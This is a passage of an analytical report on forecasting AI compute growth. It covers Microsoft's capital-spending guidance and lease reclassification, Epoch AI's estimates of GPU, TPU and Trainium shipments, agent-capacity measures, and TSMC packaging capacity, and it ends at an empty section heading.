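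In July the guidance dropped to about $175 billion. Microsoft had raised its estimate of how long its data centres and office buildings last from 15 years to 25, which changed how it classifies leases. Under US accounting rules, one test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's life, and many companies set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. More of Microsoft's future data-centre leases will therefore count as operating leases, which Microsoft leaves out of capital spending, though it includes finance leases. Hood said that investment plans for 2026 were otherwise unchanged.

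About $15 billion therefore dropped out of the total, although Microsoft's building plans had not changed. The new forecast for the following quarter was about $50 billion, below analysts' average estimate of $56 billion, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise*. Readers who don't know the reason could mistake the lower forecast for a cut in Microsoft's plans.

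In October the figure fell again, to about $170 billion. Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, after forecasting over $50 billion, and Hood attributed some of the shortfall to late deliveries of capacity from other companies (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* adds that this capacity was due under "GPU-as-a-Service" contracts, in which Microsoft rents computing power from another firm's GPUs. Hood expected it to arrive in the second half of Microsoft's fiscal year (January to June 2027). These contracts presumably affect capital spending because Microsoft treats some of them as finance leases.

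The table puts all three forecasts on the April basis by adding back the $15 billion of reclassified leases. It also assumes that the price effect stayed at $25 billion.

| Microsoft's 2026 guidance | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | $190 billion | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Growth on 2025 | 61% | 48% | 44% |
| With reclassified leases added back | $190 billion | $190 billion | $185 billion |
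| Growth on 2025 | 61% | 61% | 57% |
| Also without higher component prices | $165 billion | $165 billion | $160 billion |
| Growth on 2025 | 40% | 40% | 36% |

The announced growth rate fell by 17 percentage points in six months. The adjusted rate fell by about 4 points, entirely because of a delay. Growth of 40% is also much slower than the 61% that most people would have taken from the April call.

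Microsoft's cloud business grew faster over the same months. Azure's revenue grew by 40% in the first quarter, 43% in the second and 48% in the third, and the company expects 49% to 50% in the fourth, according to Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*. Azure earns money from equipment that is already running, and over the fiscal year Microsoft cut the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use by nearly half in its largest regions. Azure's growth is good evidence against the idea that Microsoft trimmed its plans because demand was weak. But it's a poor measure of AI compute, because Azure also sells ordinary computing and Microsoft no longer reports how much AI contributes to the growth rate.

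The lease change will also distort the share of capital spending that goes to short-lived assets. Microsoft's April plan left about $117 billion for the second half of 2026. At two-thirds of the total, short-lived assets would account for $78 billion. Excluding $15 billion of data-centre leases would raise their share from 67% to about 76%, even though the $78 billion had not changed. A reader might wrongly conclude that Microsoft had moved money into GPUs.

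### Compute outside the big totals

Companies outside the five largest own about 29% of AI compute, and some of them now have large budgets. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German survey of the companies' plans, lists 2026 spending of $85.6 billion for SpaceX and, among specialist cloud firms, $38 billion for CoreWeave and $27 billion for Nebius. Adding about $92.5 billion for Oracle brings the total to $243 billion, a third of what the big four plan to spend.

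SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, so not all of its budget is for AI. But according to Finance.ua, it plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, more than Amazon's expected total capital spending for 2026. If SpaceX spent close to that much, a forecast that followed only the big four would miss one of the largest sources of growth.

Capital spending and GPU deliveries can be only loosely connected, as at Oracle. The company's capital spending is due to rise by about two-thirds in the current fiscal year, from $55.7 billion. In its latest quarter, it delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers, almost three times as many as in the last quarter of the previous fiscal year.

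Adding these budgets together can count the same compute twice. Oracle builds data centres for customers that include OpenAI and Meta, so its spending already covers some of the compute they use. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services between November 2026 and May 2033, and that money rents hardware that Microsoft reports as its own spending or leases from others. When a specialist firm buys GPUs and leases them to Microsoft, the same chips can appear in both companies' figures, and in different quarters, because the firm buys them before the lease begins.

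Capital spending also leaves out leases that have not yet started. Microsoft has signed $329.1 billion of such leases for data centres, CNA reports, nearly three times its capital spending in 2025. Alphabet has $152 billion of leases and other obligations of this kind. Under Microsoft's new assumption about building lives, more of its leases will never count as capital spending. Epoch AI's series also leaves out operating leases, so it understates what the companies invest, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

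Meta has moved whole projects out of its accounts. Its Louisiana data centres belong to a separate company in which Meta holds 20%, and it has a similar stake in a Texas project. The two projects should cost $41 billion in total, and Meta will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. If Meta buys the chips itself, they will still count towards its capital spending, but most of the cost of the buildings won't. The hardware share of Meta's reported capital spending would then rise for the same reason as Microsoft's.

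This kind of financing is likely to spread. Epoch AI found that the five companies' cash spending on property and equipment was growing by about 70% a year and their cash from operations by only 23%, and projected that spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Meta now plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to the Finance.ua report. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI made its projection, so a cash shortfall needn't mean less compute. But it gives companies a reason to use leases and partnerships, and the more they do, the less of their compute their reported capital spending will cover.

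### The AI share as an early signal

The AI share of capital spending has almost no lead over chip sales, because a company records capital spending when equipment arrives or a lease begins, and Nvidia may have booked the sale before then. Cash-based measures can lag further. Amazon, for example, ended 2025 with more than $10 billion of infrastructure that it had acquired but not yet paid for.

The cloud companies' accounts are available quickly. By 30 October, all four companies had reported on the September quarter, while Epoch AI's latest trend estimate still relied on Nvidia results to July. The accounts therefore covered about two more months of chip purchases.

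Figures for short-lived spending might also give a better warning than the total if demand weakened. Hood told investors in July that Microsoft could respond to a change in demand by slowing its purchases of CPUs and GPUs, which are the largest part of its spending and have relatively short lead times. Construction timetables can move too, but a building already under way is harder to stop than an order for servers. A fall in demand should therefore affect short-lived spending before the total. Nobody has been able to check this with Microsoft's split, because spending has risen so fast since the AI boom began.

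The biggest weakness is coverage. Only Microsoft and Alphabet give a usable split of their capital spending, and together they made up about 46% of the big four's spending in the third quarter of 2026. Both give the split as a rounded share, and they group their assets differently. Short-lived spending is a better measure than total spending because it leaves out buildings, but converting it to H100-equivalents still requires guesses about prices, chip mix and how much of the hardware is for AI.

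Companies rarely revise the dollar amounts they publish, but they can suddenly change the definitions behind them, as Microsoft did in July. These changes especially affect percentages, because moving a lease out of total capital spending changes the share that goes to short-lived assets without changing any purchase. Spending on short-lived assets in dollars, minus the amount the company attributes to higher component prices, is a better series to follow than the share.

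## Shipment estimates: graphics processors and custom chips

Cloud companies' accounts show how much they spent, but a forecaster has to guess which chips they bought and at what price. Chip companies' results are a more direct starting point, because Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter and often says which products earned it. No company publishes a full count of its accelerators, so all shipment figures are estimates, of which Epoch AI's are probably the best documented. Epoch AI's estimates also supply the quarterly totals that every other indicator is used to predict, so an error in them distorts both the indicator and the target.

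### From revenue to GPUs

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales in five steps. One example is its estimate for the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, when Nvidia first sold Blackwell chips in volume.

1. Take Nvidia's compute revenue. Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into compute, which has been 80–85% of the total in recent years, and networking. Epoch AI sets networking aside and assumes that 95–99% of compute revenue comes from hardware, with software and cloud services making up the rest.
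2. Divide that revenue between products. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives usually say how fast a new generation is selling. Blackwell revenue that quarter was $11 billion.
3. Choose a price. From media reports and analysts' estimates, Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the main Blackwell product at the time, with a midpoint of about $37,000.
4. Divide revenue by price. After taking off 3% for software, $11 billion pays for about 287,000 GPUs.
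5. Multiply by the chip's rating. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, those GPUs provide about 730,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI then converts the result from fiscal to calendar quarters. Because 65 of the fiscal quarter's 91 days fell in 2024, about 205,000 of the GPUs belong to the fourth calendar quarter of that year. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists 201,000, so this simple version of the method comes very close to the full one.

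The price per GPU takes the most judgement to estimate. Analysts' estimates for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs run from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Epoch AI uses a lower range because part of a rack's price counts as networking revenue, and because other companies build many of the servers and collect the revenue for the parts Nvidia doesn't make. An eight-GPU H100 server sold for about 38% more than its GPUs alone. If Nvidia began selling a larger share of its GPUs in complete systems, its compute revenue per GPU would rise, and a forecaster who kept the old price would overestimate the number of GPUs sold.

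The other designers disclose less. AMD reports its AI GPUs and its ordinary server processors as one segment. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, 2025) estimates that AI GPUs fell from about 50% of that segment's revenue in late 2024 to about 30% in the second quarter of 2025, when export controls and weak demand for one GPU model hurt sales. This estimate is based mostly on what AMD's executives said about demand. For Huawei, the paper uses other analysts' counts, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis).

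### The check against Nvidia's totals

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the Blackwell figure is equivalent to 3 million packages. The last row of the table converts both sets of figures at 2.53 H100-equivalents per Blackwell package.

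| Sales through October 2025 | Nvidia | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| All GPUs | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| H100-equivalents | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The two errors nearly cancel in the number of GPUs, but not in compute, because each missing Blackwell counts for more than two extra Hoppers. A 7% error is small compared with growth of 2.5 times a year, but its timing matters more, because Nvidia sold nearly all of its Blackwells in the twelve months to October 2025. The missing 460,000 Blackwells amount to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so if Nvidia's figure is right, growth in 2025 was somewhat faster than Epoch AI's series shows.

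The Hopper row is weaker evidence than it looks because the agreement between Epoch AI's count and Nvidia's total is partly a result of fitting. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its model use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's total, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and got almost the same count as before.

Huang's and Epoch AI's figures for Hopper revenue also differ. Huang put it at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue gives $126 billion, or about $30,000 per GPU for 4.2 million GPUs. Server parts, software and a lower-grade GPU that Epoch AI leaves out could each explain some of the difference, and Huang was probably rounding. Epoch AI doesn't resolve the difference, which seems reasonable because its series is mainly used to measure growth.

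### Estimating TPUs

Google's TPUs have never had a public price, so Epoch AI has to estimate one, starting with the AI chip revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. That revenue was about $20 billion in 2025, roughly 65% of it from custom chips and the rest from networking. Google probably accounted for about 90% of the $13 billion from custom chips, or $12 billion. In one cross-check of that figure, Epoch AI assumes that Google's TPU spending grew as fast as its total capital spending. The TPU estimate is therefore not completely independent of the capital spending data it might be compared with.

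For the price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor die, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit margin:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{production cost}}{1 - \text{gross margin}}$$

A TPU v7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. At a 60% margin, Google would pay $12,500, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of $12,000. Epoch AI's margin range of 50% to 65% gives prices from $10,000 to $14,300, and the same revenue would buy 43% more chips at the lowest price than at the highest. Broadcom doesn't publish the margin, but its chief executive, Hock Tan, firmly disagreed when someone suggested on an early-2026 earnings call that it was 45–50%.

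The mix of TPU versions matters even more than the margin. The table uses Epoch AI's prices and its ratings for each chip.

| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | 74 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | 226 |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | 194 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | 40 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | 68 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | 59 |

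The TPU v6e provides three times as much compute per dollar as the v5e. The January 2026 revision, which assumed that Google moved to new versions sooner, therefore raised estimated TPU compute by 36% but units by only 5% and total cost by less than 3%. Broadcom's revenue gives a fairly good estimate of Google's spending, but the compute depends on when Google's production switched versions, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to date those switches. Nvidia's executives, by contrast, describe such changes to investors every quarter.

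For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's confidence interval is wider, relative to the estimate, for the TPU v6e than for the H100 and H200. Its table gives 791,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000, and 40,000 TPU v6e chips, with an interval of 16,000 to 72,000.

Changes in how TPUs reach buyers are making it harder to estimate TPU shipments from Broadcom's revenue. Anthropic is due to get up to a million TPU v7s, and it is buying 400,000 of them as finished racks from Broadcom for an estimated $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026). Dividing the $10 billion by Epoch AI's price of $12,000 per chip would give about 830,000 TPUs, more than twice the real number. TPU revenue is also harder to separate from Broadcom's other revenue because the company now makes custom chips for six companies, including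 OpenAI, whose first chip started shipping in the quarter to 2 August 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026). Google has also brought in a second design partner, MediaTek, for its eighth generation of TPUs, so Broadcom's revenue may no longer cover every TPU.

### How the Trainium2 estimate went wrong

Amazon doesn't report revenue for its Trainium chips, so Epoch AI (You, Somala and Edelman) first estimated their number from data centres. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that two campuses Amazon had built for Anthropic would hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. The researchers judged that this was about half of all Trainium2s, which gave a total of 2.5 million, and thought the true number was probably between 2 and 3 million. In February 2026 Amazon said that over 1.4 million had "landed", well below that range.

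Both inputs were off. Epoch AI now estimates that the two campuses had about 1.03 million chips running at the end of 2025, about 74% of Amazon's total. The lower chip count explains roughly two-fifths of the error, and the wrong share explains the rest. Counting buildings gave a fairly good minimum, but estimating the total also required knowing how many chips Amazon had elsewhere, which nobody outside the company knew.

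Almost a year earlier, in early 2025, Morgan Stanley had made a more accurate estimate. It used the packaging capacity that TSMC had set aside for Amazon to forecast that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s would be made that year. When You, Somala and Edelman cited the forecast, they thought it looked too low, but Epoch AI's current figure for 2025 is about 1.1 million. One success doesn't prove that packaging data generally give better estimates.

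The correction barely changed the estimated growth rate of Trainium2 shipments. The old estimates rose from 500,000 in 2024 to 2 million in 2025, a factor of 4, and the new ones rise from 300,000 to 1.1 million, a factor of 3.7. This agreement is limited evidence that the growth rate is right, because Epoch AI took the timing in both versions largely from the same SemiAnalysis chart. It now spreads the total over 2025 by assuming steady growth of 11% to 22% a quarter, so the series cannot show a sudden change in Amazon's shipments.

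The same is true of some other rows in the January table, which lists exactly 125,000 Trainium2s and 100,000 of Huawei's 910B chips in each of the first three quarters of 2024. Those rows are annual estimates divided into equal parts. The Nvidia and TPU rows are better for spotting an inflection, because their quarterly movement at least comes from quarterly revenue.

### Who sells the compute

The gap between chip count and compute is large for every designer. These totals for the third quarter of 2024 come from the chip-by-chip rows of the same table.

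| Designer | Chips | Share of chips | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,066,000 | 47% | 61% |
| Google | 559,000 | 25% | 13% |
| Amazon | 375,000 | 17% | 10% |
| AMD | 142,000 | 6% | 12% |
| Huawei | 113,000 | 5% | 3% |

Google and Amazon together sold or used 41% of the chips but only 23% of the compute. Amazon's shares are a little too high because the table predates the Trainium2 correction.

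Google's position has since strengthened. Broadcom's TPU compute doubled in the third quarter of 2026 while the number of chips rose 65%, to roughly 800,000 by Epoch AI's estimate, so the average TPU went from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents. If the industry stayed on its trend of growing 2.5 times a year, it sold about 9.7 million H100-equivalents that quarter, and TPUs made up about a fifth of them, compared with about 15% in late 2024. Epoch AI also found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its TPUs.

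Broadcom's accounts give a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 TPUs. Broadcom (2026) reported AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter to 2 August, and Toyo Keizai puts the custom-chip share at 73%, or $12.2 billion. At $12,000 each, the TPUs would cost $9.6 billion. That leaves $2.6 billion for other customers' chips and the extra cost of racks, which seems plausible, although Epoch AI's quarter may not match Broadcom's exactly.

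The number of TPUs is also a poor guide to their compute over longer periods. Google received about 609,000 TPUs in the last quarter of 2024, equivalent in compute to 283,000 H100s. By the third quarter of 2026, the number of chips had risen by about 31%, while their compute had risen about sevenfold. These figures come from different editions of Epoch AI's estimates, but revisions are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

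### Forecasts of servers and units

Many published forecasts of the shift to custom chips count servers or chips. Press reports often repeat one from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. It expects custom chips to be in 27.8% of AI servers shipped in 2026, with their shipments growing 44.6% against 16.1% for GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). On its own site, TrendForce predicts that Google's TPU shipments will grow by over 40% in 2026 and remain the highest of any cloud company's.

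If all three headline figures describe the same servers, custom chips had 23.6% of shipments in 2025, and total AI server shipments will grow by about 23% in 2026. Compute sold has been growing by about 150% a year, so growth in the number of servers accounts for a small part of the increase, and the rest comes from more powerful servers. Server counts are also an imprecise measure, because a server can hold eight GPUs, while Nvidia's main Blackwell system puts 72 in one rack.

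Other forecasts are similar. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) forecasts that the ten largest companies' shipments of servers with custom chips will triple between 2024 and 2027, or grow about 44% a year. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) forecasts growth of 35% a year in value and 18% in units for accelerators and AI processors of all kinds. These forecasts may be right, but they move too slowly to show much about compute, and a change in them could easily reflect a switch to larger chips.

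Figures reported as shipments may measure revenue rather than units. Toyo Keizai reports that Broadcom's custom-chip shipments rose more than 3.5-fold in the year to the quarter that ended in August. If custom chips went from 65% to 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue, its custom-chip revenue rose about 3.6-fold over the same period, so the reported figure is probably revenue growth.

Unit forecasts for TPUs have also risen quickly. Peddie noted in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that forecasts of 2026 production had jumped from about 2 million to about 4 million, with 7 million expected in 2028. By July 2026, TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) reported about twice that for 2028. UBS forecast 3.7 million TPUs from Broadcom in 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom’s AI chips will go head-to-head* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates imply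 about 1.3 million for the second and third quarters together, so reaching UBS's forecast would take about 2.4 million in the first and fourth.

### New compute or the same parts shared differently

A rising share of custom chips could mean that AI compute is about to grow faster, because a company with a fixed budget can get much more compute from them. Per H100-equivalent, a TPU v7 costs Google about $5,200 and a B300 costs its buyers about $17,000. The TPU figure leaves out much of the design work, which Google pays for separately, but including it would not close the gap. The threat of switching to custom chips may also lower costs. SemiAnalysis argues that competition from TPUs saved OpenAI about 30% on its computing costs before OpenAI had installed any TPUs.

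Custom chips also bring in buyers. SemiAnalysis points out that the TPU v7 is the first version that outside companies can buy outright. Anthropic and OpenAI now order chips through Broadcom themselves. If these companies raise money that would not otherwise have gone into GPUs, total demand rises.

The opposing argument is that money does not currently limit production. Epoch AI counts TPUs and Trainium chips as using the same advanced wafers, memory and packaging as Nvidia's GPUs, so when those are scarce, each TPU takes parts that could have gone into a GPU. Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* (2026) reports that Tan told investors demand exceeded even the doubled output for which Broadcom had secured parts for 2027. On this view, Broadcom's growth mostly reflects its success in reserving parts.

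The parts argument is stronger for 2026, but the mix of chips can still affect total compute because chips differ in how much of the scarce part they use. The TPU v7 has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, or 82 per H100-equivalent, while the B300 has 114 per H100-equivalent. If memory limits production, a gigabyte used in TPU v7s instead of B300s provides 38% more 8-bit arithmetic. The gain disappears if the TPUs replace B200s, which have only 76 gigabytes per H100-equivalent.

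The effect of custom chips gaining share may reverse with the next generation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy*, Google's TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of memory and does 10.1 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. Nvidia's Rubin has the same amount of memory and does 35 quadrillion. Epoch AI notes that a chip's peak speed usually halves when the numbers it processes are twice as long. If both chips follow that rule, the TPU 8i will equal about 2.6 H100s and Rubin about 8.8, so the TPU 8i will need about 113 gigabytes per H100-equivalent and Rubin 33. A shift from Rubin to the TPU 8i would then reduce the 8-bit compute that a given amount of memory supports by about 70%. The two chips use different generations of memory, so a gigabyte for one doesn't exactly replace a gigabyte for the other, but a rising share for custom chips could mean faster compute growth in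 2026 and slower growth in 2027.

A forecaster can partly tell the two explanations apart by watching the rest of the market. TPUs added about 1 million H100-equivalents between the second and third quarters of 2026. If the whole industry had grown on trend, it would have added about 2.0 million, so everyone else would have grown by about 15% instead of the usual 26%. Sharing out the same parts would slow growth elsewhere, but so would a pause before Nvidia's Rubin, and one quarter isn't enough to tell which is responsible. If Nvidia's growth stays low after Rubin is shipping in volume, reallocation becomes the likelier explanation.

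### Capacity to run AI agents

Peak arithmetic speed is a weak guide to how many AI agents a chip can run, because an agent working through a long task spends much of its time reading from memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which models how many requests a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of Epoch AI's findings, the model assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, memory size, memory speed, links to other chips and how well it handles short number formats.

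By the index, the GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia pairs with its own processor, serves eight times as many agents as an H200, although its 8-bit rating is only about 2.5 times as high. Because of gaps like this, the agent capacity of all chips sold to date grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. By mid-2026 Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the agent capacity but only 50% of the 8-bit compute. The TPU v7 provided about 14% of the agent capacity.

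These figures are modelled, and when Epoch AI compared the index with the real performance of one model, Kimi K3, on a GB300, the chip served only about half as many requests as predicted. If every chip falls short by half, the growth rate doesn't change. If all Blackwells fall short by half and every other chip reaches its full rate, agent capacity would still have grown at least 2.9 times, faster than 8-bit compute. The gap between the two growth rates therefore looks real, even if 4.6 is too high. Measured results could settle the size of the gap. Artificial Analysis has built a benchmark that replays real coding-agent sessions and finds the largest number of agents a system can run per megawatt.

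The index also points to a slowdown that 8-bit compute doesn't show. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Because these additions are growing more slowly than the total, the total's growth has to slow from its current 4.6-fold rate. Epoch AI expects the move from the GB300 to Rubin to raise agent capacity per GPU about 2.2 times, compared with an eightfold gain from the H200 to the GB300.

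By the rule of thumb for number formats, Rubin's 8-bit rating would be about 3.5 times the B300's. The H100-equivalent understated the gain in agent capacity when Blackwell replaced Hopper, and it would overstate the gain when Rubin replaces Blackwell. In 2027, growth in 8-bit compute might speed up while growth in agent capacity slows down.

UBS analysts quoted by Mint judged the TPU v7 comparable to the GB300 at running models but only about half as good at training them, although the two chips have similar 8-bit ratings. Epoch AI considers the H100-equivalent most accurate for training, but even there it may be off by a factor of two when comparing chips from different designers. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports Tan's claim that the TPU 8i matches or beats Rubin, despite having less than a third of its peak speed. Tan sells the TPU 8i, but his claim could be true for work that depends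 mostly on memory.

### How much warning shipments give

Shipment estimates do not lead compute sold, because they measure it. They also appear later than the company accounts they draw on. Broadcom published its results on 2 September, a month after its quarter ended, and Epoch AI published its estimate for TPUs on 4 November. But a forecaster who used only the September accounts would have seen AI chip revenue rise 54% from the previous quarter, about half the growth in TPU compute that Epoch AI found.

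The breakdown by chip type gives some warning of changes in growth, because a new generation takes several quarters to replace the old one. Blackwell was about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next. At Epoch AI's prices, that change alone would raise the compute sold per dollar by about 21%. After the January results, a forecaster could have expected a jump in early 2025 that would fade once Blackwell had taken over, and growth did fall from 43% to 12% a quarter. The mix of chips can therefore forecast a temporary rise in growth and the slowdown that follows. It is much less useful for forecasting a lasting change in growth, although it can stop a forecaster from mistaking a temporary slowdown for one.

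Epoch AI's series covers the great majority of AI compute, but its coverage is getting worse. It has left out the custom chips that Microsoft and Meta design, which were small in 2025, and in February 2026 it also left out Amazon's new Trainium3 for lack of data. Every new custom chip starts with little or no public information on volumes. If buyers keep moving towards such chips, the series will miss some of the newest compute until a company like Amazon discloses a total, and growth will look slower than it is. The risk is greatest for the designers that disclose least, whose past figures have also needed the largest revisions. Nvidia's share of the data is still large enough, and its accounts detailed enough, that a lasting change in total growth should show within a quarter or two. However, a forecaster who sees a slowdown only in Nvidia's numbers would need to check Broadcom's before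 believing it.

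## Factory estimates: chip packaging and advanced production lines

Every accelerator passes through wafer and packaging lines, mostly TSMC's, weeks before it is sold, so data on those lines could show a change in growth earlier than shipment estimates do. TSMC publishes its spending plans and its revenue by chip generation, but not its packaging capacity, how full each line is or how much of its output goes into accelerators. Outside analysts estimate all three. The best-documented estimates are in Epoch AI's chip-components dataset, which covers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025.

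### How Epoch AI measures factory use

For each component, Epoch AI divides the amount that the four designers used by the world's supply.

The estimate of advanced-node wafer supply comes from TSMC's accounts. TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometre wafers was $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity at these nodes, so the world total was about 445,000. The same calculation at $17,500 a wafer gives 640,000 wafers for the 5-nanometre family, which includes the process used to make Blackwell.

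For packaging, Epoch AI relies on year-end figures from analysts and the trade press, which put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes capacity rose linearly between those dates.

Epoch AI estimates packaging wafer use from its counts of chips sold. It dates each chip's production eight to ten weeks before its sale, adds unsold chips, and divides by the number of good chips per wafer. By this estimate, Nvidia used about 377,000 packaging wafers in 2025, or 59% of supply.

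Many of these inputs, such as wafer prices, yields and capacities, are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing values at random from plausible ranges. It reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of results. That range doesn't reflect errors shared by every run, such as any caused by assuming that capacity changes in a straight line between year-ends. In a meaningful share of the runs for the first quarter of 2025, the designers' estimated use of packaging exceeded the estimated capacity. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly figures.

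### Circularity and outside checks

The demand-side chip counts come from the same sales series a forecaster would want to predict, so estimated packaging use leads sales because of how it is calculated. A statistical test would find a strong relationship between the two even if real factory activity were unrelated to sales.

Most chips made in the newest quarter, the last of 2025, went on sale in 2026, so Epoch AI also had to estimate those sales. For Amazon, it extended the steady growth it had assumed for 2025, and for Google, it used Broadcom's revenue guidance.

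Comparing the dataset with other analysts' estimates is therefore more informative than checking its own consistency. The table shows Epoch AI's and JPMorgan's estimates of CoWoS wafers, in thousands.

| Designer and year | Epoch AI | JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187 | 192 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49 | 45 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55 | 52 |
| Google, 2024 | 51 | 70 |
| Google, 2025 | 81 | 96 |

Epoch AI's and JPMorgan's figures for Nvidia and AMD are close. JPMorgan's Google figures cover everything that Broadcom packages, which may include chips for Meta. The two sources also disagree about the growth in Google's use, which rose 59% in 2025 by Epoch AI's count and 37% by JPMorgan's. Estimates from the trade site SemiWiki agree with Epoch AI's on AMD's and Google's shares of packaging, but this check is weaker because SemiWiki also supplied some of the capacity figures that Epoch AI divides by.

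SemiAnalysis's counts provide a check on Epoch AI's wafer estimates. For TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, Epoch AI's count was 13% higher in the first quarter of 2025 and 4% higher in the last. Both gaps are small, but Epoch AI's count grew 64% between those quarters, while SemiAnalysis's grew 79%. Epoch AI uses a price of $20,000 per wafer throughout, while SemiAnalysis's counts imply that the average price fell from about $22,700 to $20,800. The checks support the dataset's annual levels much better than its quarterly changes, which forecasters need to spot when growth speeds up or slows down.

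### Packaging in 2025

The four designers used about 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86%. Epoch AI says capacity roughly doubled during 2025, but its figures show a 69% rise, from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000.

The table reconstructs the quarterly amounts from the midpoints of the year-end capacity figures.

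| Quarter of 2025 | Capacity (thousand wafers) | Share used by the four designers | Wafers used (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 125 | 99% | 123 |
| Q2 | 149 | 83% | 124 |
| Q3 | 173 | 86% | 149 |
| Q4 | 198 | 84% | 166 |

The designers' share fell by 16 percentage points between the first and second quarters, even though they used almost the same number of wafers. The whole drop came from growth in supply, which Epoch AI assumed was steady. If TSMC added most of the new capacity in the second half of the year, packaging stayed scarce for longer than the dataset shows.

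Neither the share nor the number of wafers would have predicted sales. Chips that TSMC packaged in the second quarter mostly went on sale in the third, when compute sold rose 28%, but flat packaging use and a falling share might well have led a forecaster to expect a slowdown. The mismatch arose partly because some first-quarter packaging went into H20 chips that export controls then left unsold, so packaging use in that quarter was high compared with sales.

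Compute per packaging wafer was also roughly 1.5 times as high in 2025 as in 2024, mostly because Blackwell was replacing Hopper. Nvidia, AMD and Google together used about 287,000 packaging wafers in 2024 and 513,000 in 2025, a rise of 79%, while compute sold by the whole industry rose 170%. Packaging use therefore misses a large part of compute growth, as capital spending does.

The 84% at the end of 2025 is also not a utilisation rate, because the other 16% could be packaging for designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, idle capacity, partners' stocks or error. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out into 2026, so the lines may have been full. The total can also hide differences between lines. Trade reports in mid-2025 described stocks building up in the older version of CoWoS while the version that Blackwell uses stayed in short supply.

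### Packaging plans for 2026 and 2027

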